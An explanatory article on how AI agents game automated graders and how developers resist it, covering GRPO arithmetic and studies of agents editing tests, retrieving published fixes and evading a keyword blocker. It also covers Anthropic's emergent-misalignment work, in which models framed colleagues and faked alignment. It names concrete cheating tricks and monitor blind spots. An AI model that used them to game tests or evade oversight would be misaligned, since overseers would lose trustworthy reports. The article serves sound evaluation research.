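# How automated graders for AI agents are gamed, and how exact checks and expert judgement are used to resist it

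## What automated graders for agents do and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a folder of files. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, research questions and operate desktop programs. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and an automated grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of software tests, a script that inspects a database or file after the agent has finished, or a second language model that marks the work against written criteria. Developers also use these scores in training, where a grader is usually called a "verifier".

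A grader checks a stand-in for what people want. Passing tests stands in for working code, for example, and a high user rating for a helpful conversation (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). The stand-in is often easier to achieve than what people want.

### One task from instruction to score

Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an example task in which an agent must fix a login check that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

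Benchmark builders usually put such a job in a folder. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much packaged know-how helps agents, the folder holds an instruction in plain language, an environment, a reference solution and a verifier. The environment is a container, a small, isolated computer system with the faulty code inside. The reference solution, called the gold patch in coding benchmarks, is a repair that the builders know works. The agent is not supposed to see it.

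An agent asked to fix a login bug reads the instruction, opens the code, changes a few lines, runs the program and reports that it has fixed the bug. That is one attempt, and evaluators usually run several because results vary. The transcript is the full record of an attempt: messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. The outcome is the state the agent leaves behind, here the edited code. The transcript may not match the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

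The grader then tries to log in with an empty password and with a missing one, and checks that the program refuses both. *Meta-Task* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, adds the tests to the container only at this stage. A script runs them and writes the score, 1 or 0, to a file.

A grader can be wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when it accepts work that is wrong or that the agent did not do. A false negative occurs when it rejects work that is right. The reference solution helps to find both kinds of error before any agent has tried the task. If the reference solution fails the tests, the tests are too strict or the task is broken. *SkillsBench* admits no task until its reference solution passes. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 1,530 command-line tasks, also checks whether the tests are too lenient. Its builders cut pieces out of the reference solution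 and require every incomplete version to fail at least one test. For example, a login fix that rejects an empty password but still accepts a missing one should fail. The tests may still accept other wrong answers, since an agent's wrong answer need not look like a right answer with a piece missing.

### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic's guide divides graders by what does the judging.

| Grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
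|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Software tests, text matching, inspection of the final state | Fast, cheap, reproducible, easy to debug | Rejects valid work in an unexpected form; misses nuance |
| Model | Scoring against a rubric, comparing two outputs, comparing with a reference | Flexible; copes with open-ended work | Verdicts vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
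| Human | Expert review, crowd ratings, spot checks | The standard for calibrating model graders | Slow and expensive; experts are scarce |

Most code graders are exact checks, programmed tests that always give the same verdict on the same evidence. On the login job, they can determine whether the program refuses an empty password, but not whether a colleague would want to maintain the new code. The example therefore adds a model judge with a rubric, a list of criteria for code quality. The example also includes a check for a record of the blocked login in the security log.

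Exact checks and model judges tend to err in different directions, though not uniformly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, one rule-based answer checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. Rules that compare an answer with a key can reject correct answers over differences in format, such as "1/2" against "0.5". Test suites are also exact checks, but they mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can fail on inputs that nobody thought to test. Gupta and Joshi argue that what a checker looks at and who wrote it matter more than its type.

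Judges sometimes wrongly approve responses that consist only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, approved such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 approved them 6.0% of the time. Training a judge on truncated responses labelled "incorrect" reduced the rate to 0.1%, but the researchers tested this fix only on fixed examples, not against an agent in training that could look for new phrases.

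False negatives can distort a result just as badly. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. The model scored 95% after the repairs and with a less restrictive software scaffold around it. It is unclear how much of the rise came from changes to the grader alone. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the same model failed a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

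Anthropic advises using exact checks where possible and model judges where necessary, and reserving human review for validation. It prefers grading what the agent produced to grading the steps it took, because agents find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It suggests using a separate model judge for each dimension of quality and letting judges answer "Unknown" when there is too little evidence. It also says that two experts working independently on a task should reach the same verdict.

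When a task has several graders, the evaluator can require all of them to pass, add up weighted scores and set a pass mark, or combine the two methods. Suppose the login job gives 50 points for the tests, 30 for code quality and 20 for the log entry, with a pass mark of 50. Code that fails the tests because it still accepts an empty password in some cases can then pass on code quality and the log entry alone. A hybrid avoids this by requiring the tests to pass and using weighted scores for the rest.

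Requiring work to pass every grader also means that less wrong work is accepted but more right work is rejected. Suppose two graders each accept 10% of wrong work and reject 5% of right work. If their mistakes are independent, together they accept only 1% of wrong work but reject 9.75% of right work. Model judges' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

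### What the errors do to a score

Suppose an agent solves 30% of its tasks, and the grader passes 95% of correct attempts and 10% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are correct and 700 are incorrect. The grader passes 285 of the correct attempts and 70 of the incorrect ones, 355 in all. The reported score is therefore 35.5%, and about a fifth of the passed attempts are incorrect.

In general the reported score is

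reported = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate,

where TPR is the share of right work that the grader accepts (0.95 here) and FPR the share of wrong work it accepts (0.10). Five and a half points of inflation may look tolerable. But the same grader does much worse on hard tasks, where there is more wrong work to accept. If the agent truly solves 5%, the grader reports 14.25%, and two thirds of the passes are wrong. It also squeezes differences: agents at 30% and 40% come out 8.5 points apart. An evaluator who has measured both error rates against experts can undo the distortion, provided the rates stay put.

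The 10% figure is the share of wrong work the grader accepts from an agent that makes ordinary mistakes. If an agent has learned which wrong work gets through, the same grader will accept a far higher share of its wrong work, even though the grader's code hasn't changed.

### Honest errors, shortcuts and tampering

Reward hacking means earning a high score without accomplishing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two overlapping sources. One is a flawed scoring rule, which is fixed by changing what earns points. The other is an environment that contains a bug or leaves a constraint unstated, in which case the scoring rule is reasonable and the environment needs fixing.

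In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a simulated robot that misled human graders. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to hold it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

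With today's agents, people often use "cheating" for three different things.

An honest error is wrong work that the grader accepts even though the attempt was not meant to fool it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty response as a proper refusal. A program that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Benchmark builders can expose this flaw by running a do-nothing program before release. To fix it, they need a check that only an agent with some understanding of the ticket rules can pass.

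A shortcut is a way to satisfy the grader that nobody told the agent to avoid. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old transcripts for such cases. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes one in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check in a program fail. It disabled the check, and the tests passed. In another case, the task was to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular vulnerability. Some agents overwhelmed the server with traffic instead, and they got the point because the grader checked only whether the server still responded. The benchmark's developers have since released a version that closes several such loopholes.

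An agent that looks up the answer can submit correct code and pass the tests, but its score is then a misleading measure of its ability. Anthropic noticed Claude reading the version history left over from earlier attempts at the same task. Starting every attempt from a clean environment removes that history.

Tampering is interference with the grader itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, distinguishes changes to the software that runs the tests from changes to the tests and their expected answers. CAISI found the second kind on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, where agents edited test files to change expected outputs or skip failing tests. These edits did not work because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. Restoring the files is a simple form of isolation, which means keeping the grader's files, processes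 and answers where the agent cannot read or change them.

According to NIST's *Background* to the same findings, the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution departs from the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. That seems right for the score, since an accepted blank page and an accepted act of sabotage inflate it equally. But what the agent was trying to do matters a great deal to anyone who plans to use it, and it also determines the repair. Honest errors call for better tests, tampering calls for isolation, and shortcuts call for either a closed loophole or a stated rule. A stated rule is weak protection on its own. In a 2025 table from the evaluation organisation METR that Rogero reprints, adding "Please do not reward hack" to the prompt lowered the rate of reward hacking only from 80% to 70%.

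*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports successful grader gaming in at least 0.2% of CAISI's logs on SWE-bench Verified and at least 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark with the overwhelmed servers. Failed attempts were much more common. By July 2026, every model that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested for cheating had tried it at least some of the time, according to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute counts both forbidden and out-of-scope actions as cheating, and its definition does not imply an intent to deceive.

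### When the score becomes a reward

When a grader is used only to measure an agent, a false positive makes the score too high but doesn't change the agent, and an evaluator who finds the flaw can grade the saved work again. In training, the scores are used to change the agent. A common method has the model attempt each task several times, compares the scores within each group, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely, including any that used a shortcut the grader accepted.

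In the earlier example, suppose training teaches the agent a trick that gets half of its wrong work accepted, while its true success rate falls from 30% to 20%. The reported score rises from 35.5% to 59%, so anyone watching the score would conclude that training was going well.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models grader errors that occur at random. With such errors, learning continues more slowly as long as the grader accepts right work more often than wrong work, and reverses if it accepts wrong work more often. The grader in the example, which accepts 95% of right work and 10% of wrong work, would still allow learning if its errors were random. But real graders err in patterns, and a model can learn to trigger those errors, which it cannot do with random ones.

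In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker that had the right answers but into which they planted one flaw at a time. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and later caught up. Wrong acceptances did lasting harm. With a checker that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a sound checker (the figures are from Gupta and Joshi's survey). When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, as the models began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output rather than just adding the word to good answers. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Because these are toy problems with artificial flaws, the results show what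 can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a milder effect in a naturally occurring case. It compared loose and stricter tests for training on short programming exercises. The loose tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems hardly differed. Models of three unrelated designs already produced the same characteristic wrong programs before any training, and the loose tests rewarded these programs but did not make them more common. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the problem.

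Training data alone cannot show a developer whether a verifier has accepted wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on a verifier's scores. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is right and in one where some are wrong, training produces the same record in both, including every gradient. No monitor that sees only that record can tell the two worlds apart, and no method that relies on it alone can guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without also losing right answers. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work and that nothing besides its verdicts bears on correctness. Audits supply the missing information by checking whether a sample of the accepted answers is really right. In the paper's experiments, a correction built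 on partial audits reduced the accepted errors and raised the share of correct answers.

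## Qwen's coding agents: how a test-suite reward teaches a shortcut

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trains agents to fix software by rewarding them when the tests pass. In 2026 it reported that one of these agents had learned during training to fetch the published fix from the internet. The arithmetic of a common training method shows how an occasional shortcut can become an agent's usual behaviour.

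### Eight attempts, one of them a shortcut

The method, which compares several attempts at the same task, is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. A group often has eight attempts, each scored 1 or 0, and GRPO works out an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. An update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

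*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) explains that with pass/fail scores, the advantage takes only two values within a group, both determined by the pass rate. If the pass rate is p, each pass gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard bug. Seven are honest and fail. In the eighth, the agent finds the published repair, copies it and passes. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the copied attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. Everything the model learns from this task comes from the verifier wrongly passing the copy. A verifier that detected the copy would score all eight attempts 0. Every score would then equal the average, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, a case that *Are Verifier Errors Independent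 Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) also discusses.

A toy calculation shows how the shortcut can spread. In this calculation, each update multiplies the probability of a kind of attempt by e^(0.2 × advantage), where 0.2 is an arbitrary step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the shortcut starts at 12.5% of attempts and no honest attempt ever passes, its share rises to 21%, 30%, 40% and 50% over the first four updates and exceeds 90% after the ninth. Once seven attempts in eight use the shortcut, each of them has an advantage of only +0.4, but the one remaining honest failure has an advantage of −2.6. *Rate or Fate?* compares the process to natural selection among ways of answering. Real training is slower and messier because each update combines many tasks.

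Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which the shortcut's share of the accepted answers grows when some honest attempts also pass. Two forces affect that share. One always favours the shortcut and, other things equal, gets stronger as the shortcut's share grows. The other depends on what the model learns from its right answers. If the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones help the shortcut even more, they add to its growth, but if they help it less, they can stop that growth.

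The model is most likely to learn the shortcut on hard tasks, because few honest attempts pass. On an easy task where six honest attempts and one shortcut pass, each of the seven gets only +0.4, and honest work receives six times as much reinforcement in total as the shortcut. Dividing by the standard deviation increases this risk. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to the hardest and easiest tasks. A lone pass among eight attempts then gets 2.6 times as much reinforcement as a pass on a task that the model solves half the time. The ratio is still 1.75 without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO.

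Verifiers can also reject honest solutions to hard tasks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a verifier wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

### How the agent found the published fixes

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that anyone can download. To train its software-engineering skills, the team built tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code on GitHub, splitting each into the faulty code, the fix and the tests that tell them apart. The reward depended on whether the agent had completed the task at the end. The team subtracted points for running out of turns and for badly formed tool calls, but neither penalty depended on where the agent got its fix. The team also removed tasks that the model already found very easy. This is sensible,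 but it raises the share of tasks on which a lone shortcut earns a large advantage.

The fix for a bug taken from GitHub is usually public. A copy of the project can also contain the fix in its later history. The team knew of this leak and took the standard precautions, deleting the copy's branches, tags and stored links to the online project. But later in training, agents reconnected the local copy to GitHub, or downloaded the project or its history again.

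The team blocked any tool call that contained both a link to a code repository and a keyword for network access, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. It did not want to cut off the network entirely, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation.

The report plots performance on SWE-bench Verified over the course of training, with and without this blocker. With the blocker, the average number of turns per attempt rose from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the real fixes as it became more capable, so its score in that run is not a reliable measure of its skill. The team inspected transcripts by hand and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the behaviour, but the report gives no rates. A keyword rule also catches only the methods its designers anticipated.

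Shortcuts also appeared earlier, when the team used another agent to build the test environments. Some of the verifiers that agent produced did not work as real checks, so the team added automated detection to filter them out.

### Four kinds of reward

Retrieval remained a problem in later work. For *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, the Qwen team reviewed transcripts of an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on its training tasks. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories and disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. The agent passed 60.0% of attempts overall, but only 41.5% of those in which it tampered with the software running the tests. It retrieved a solution in 4.3% of attempts and passed 72.3% of those. Retrieval still helped the agent pass in this environment and tampering apparently did not, although these are only associations, since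 an agent may tamper mostly on tasks it is already failing.

The team then added a monitor that checks each transcript for suspicious ways of obtaining information, such as looking up the original pull request, and reduces the reward when it finds one. Periodically, a reviewing agent searches new transcripts for shortcuts the monitor does not yet cover, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table compares Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. "All passes" is the sum of the paper's rates for flagged and unflagged passes.

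| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Unflagged passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Unflagged passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

The agent trained without the monitor had better test results, but more than half of its passes on SWE-bench Verified involved a flagged shortcut. The paper also reports that the agent's pass rate could stay high late in training while its unflagged passes fell sharply. The same monitor was used both to penalize shortcuts and to count them, so any shortcut missing from its list would count as clean work. Updating the list reduces this problem but cannot rule it out.

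Tests are of little use for judging how a web page looks, so the team tried a model judge that scores screenshots and code against a checklist averaging 25.9 items. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When the team used judges of this kind as a reward, models learned to raise their scores by writing increasingly long code. A different kind of judge, which uses recordings of a browser operating the page, avoided this problem. Using it to select training examples raised an intermediate model's score on an internal human evaluation from 78 to 84.

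For everyday programming work, the team used its own senior engineers' reactions to a coding assistant. A model labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation. After the opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' replies were negative and 3.5% were positive, since satisfied people tend to move on to the next request. A model trained towards approved work and away from rejected work scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained to imitate the same conversations. The team chose not to train a reward model on these reactions because it expected a stronger agent to exploit the gap between the reward model's scores and what users want.

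The fourth reward was for building whole programs from a description, and its verifier was an agent that inspected and ran the code. Early versions often read the code without running it, repaired faults before grading, or excused failing tests. With better instructions, the verifier picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but a still longer list of rules lowered this to 59.6%. Training on examples selected by the verifier gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random examples and 24.8 for the full set, which was about twice as large.

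*The Verification Horizon* assesses rewards by whether they are practical to run at the scale of training, reflect what users want, and keep working as the agent gets stronger. No kind of grader meets all three standards, since tests cover too little of what users want, model judges are too easy to exploit, and expert review is too slow. The paper concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. Its experiments show weaknesses in each reward the team tried, but the conclusion about all fixed rewards goes further than the experiments and rests mainly on theoretical argument.

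### Does reinforcement learning raise the rate?

A shortcut can become more common during training because the model learns it there, or because the model already used it sometimes and training selects for it. Comparing finished models gives some evidence of which happened but cannot prove it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task can be solved honestly, but shortcuts are available, as they are in many public benchmarks. A grader outside the agent's environment checks the answer, and a separate set of rules searches the agent's logs for shortcuts, so an attempt can be both correct and exploitative. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers, which the instructions had not mentioned, and copied them in two steps instead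 of the eight or so needed to solve the task honestly.

The main comparison is between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which the company then trained mostly on example answers, used shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%, do not overlap.

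Reinforcement learning may account for only part of this large gap, because Thaman notes that the two models differ in their whole training after pretraining. V3's examples may have taught it to avoid shortcuts, which R1-Zero never learned to do. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show a difference in the same direction. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, used shortcuts in 0.9% of cases, and its reasoning model o3 in 11.8%. But a high rate is evidently not inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no shortcuts on the standard tasks, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their training too.

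Thaman made the environment harder to exploit by restricting file access, protecting the grading code, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading code was the most effective single measure, followed by restricting file access.

On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although that last increase is too small to be significant by itself. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Agents may turn to shortcuts when honest work takes more effort, but longer attempts also give them more chances to find one.

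Controlled training gives stronger evidence. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and must find the rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones. A proper answer might be that trains with a red car go east. A model can instead list the eastbound trains, and a verifier that checks only the given trains will accept the list. The researchers' better verifier gives every train and car a new name before checking the answer, so a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

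The experiment compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in which verifier supplied the reward during training. With the weak verifier, the rewarded score and the score from a stricter check rose together until about step 250. The rewarded score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the better verifier, the gap stayed near zero. In this experiment, the flaw in the weak verifier caused the shortcut to spread.

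Finished models given the same test again took more shortcuts on harder puzzles, with 40 on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. OLMo-3 32B, an open model, took none in 1,000 puzzles. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same training plus more reinforcement learning, took 13. These two models are more closely matched than the DeepSeek pair, but they differ far less in how often they took shortcuts.

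*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines where the habit starts. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can change both. The reward depends on whether the test passes, while the researchers separately check whether the expression solves the original problem.

Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the real task. The researchers then tried training models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated after this initial training. Once reinforcement learning began, several learned to cheat within about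 100 steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated in 96% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same training.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples first and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any repair they tried. Reducing the reward for detected cheating also worked, and the model kept improving. Instructions not to alter the tests suppressed cheating but damaged honest performance, which fell to zero under the strictest wording. On the same task, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reduced cheating by adding a second reward learned from demonstrations, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

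The habit carried over to other programming problems. Among the solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests on the benchmark HumanEval, a model judge flagged 41% as cheating after training, up from 4% before. (Anthropic's 2025 experiment looked for wider effects on a model's conduct.)

In contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that training on loose tests did not make wrong programs more common, even when one run continued for twice as long. But the models were small, and the errors were of a different kind, mostly particular wrong programs that happened to pass particular tests.

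*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. The researchers trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of verifier errors fixed and varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on others, while rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so.

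Wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers before training. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a larger learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about the earlier studies. A toy model cannot confirm it, but the hypothesis fits those studies well. Copying a published fix can work on almost any task built from a public project, and listing the trains works on every train puzzle, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually works only on that one exercise. The hypothesis also suggests first repairing the verifier errors that let the model repeat the same mistake across problems. In the multiplication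 experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors left the model's true accuracy up to 38 points apart, depending on whether they removed those errors.

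## Anthropic's 2025 experiment: what else a model learns when shortcuts are rewarded

Khalifa and colleagues found that a model rewarded for cheating on one kind of programming problem also cheated on others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in situations unrelated to code.

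Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, where models trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Those models were trained on examples of the bad behaviour, while Anthropic's models picked it up from a grader that accepted shortcuts.

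### The experiment and its replications

Anthropic taught the model about the shortcuts in advance in two ways, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute. One was to explain the shortcuts in the instructions for each task. The other, called synthetic document finetuning, was to first train the model on invented articles and papers that described them. The shortcuts were to end the program with a success signal before the tests ran, to return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, and to change the test report from "failed" to "passed".

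Anthropic then ran reinforcement learning in real coding environments from its production training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reports that Anthropic found it very hard to get Claude to discover the shortcuts without such help. So the environments were realistic, but the model learned about their flaws in an unrealistic way.

Six tests measured wider misbehaviour. Some asked the model about its goals or its views on AI, and others put it in staged scenarios. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a version of one scenario, in which the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will give it a larger role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can then frame a colleague by inventing a violation.

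Reading about the shortcuts did not by itself raise the misalignment score, at least when the documents were heavily diluted with ordinary text. After the models learned to use the shortcuts in training, misbehaviour appeared in all six tests. The models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims. Some also acted against human oversight.

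Other groups have had mixed results. Golechha et al. trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores rose unevenly. In the most misaligned run that relied on documents alone, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of cases, but its average misalignment score across the tests was only 12.8%. A comparison model trained without working shortcuts also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole rise.

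Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the shortcuts in the instructions. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning shortcuts led to almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments without describing any shortcuts, and both models discovered shortcuts themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both models still scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, about the same as before training. Even when the training prompt called reward hacking evil and the models did it anyway, no wider misbehaviour followed.

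### From "I cheat here" to a broader character

The proposed explanation is that the model generalises from its actions to its character, which Golechha and colleagues describe as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". In the text used to train language models, people who cheat often do other bad things too. On this account, rewarding a model for cheating also makes other bad behaviour more likely.

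Jose and Stastny tested part of this idea by giving a model a new association. They trained it on documents that linked reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, then rewarded it for cheating. The model's answers to ethical questions then showed more of this preference. Rewarding the same cheating had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. The effect of rewarding cheating therefore depends partly on what the model already associates with it.

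Weakening an existing association was harder. The researchers trained another model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents.

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a set of tricks for coding tasks rather than a general character. The same two models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when the researchers trained them on examples of insecure code. The documents and hints used in the other experiments may explain the difference, because they could teach a model to see many separate tricks as one bad trait. Yudelson and Ivanov also say that their training may have been too weak. A third possibility is that a test of answers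 alone misses a small change. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, a version of GPT-4o trained on reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters was more active than in a comparison model.

### Three remedies

Anthropic's first remedy was to prevent the cheating. If the shortcut is not rewarded, the model has no cheating to generalise from. Jose and Stastny confirmed this with a repaired version of their environment, in which the models did not become more misaligned. Of the three remedies, only this one also stops cheating from inflating the score, but the developer has to find the loophole first.

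The second remedy was to give the model ordinary safety training, based on people's preferences about chat responses, after it had learned to cheat. Misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled chat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was solved.

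The third remedy was to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. Two papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced this method in October 2025. In the one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and removes the request when people use the model. The other found that a single added system prompt could reduce the side effects of training on bad examples. In one prompt of this kind, reproduced in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the developers ask the model to reward hack whenever it can, because this will help them understand their environments.

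In Anthropic's experiment, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated on the coding tasks. This supports the explanation based on character, because the rewarded actions were the same but cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude.

Inoculation prompting also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose inoculated models cheated but were otherwise about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit. They compared six prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the highest misalignment on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. The model also learned to cheat soonest when the prompt asked for it, which is a drawback if the developer wants honest solutions as well as good character.

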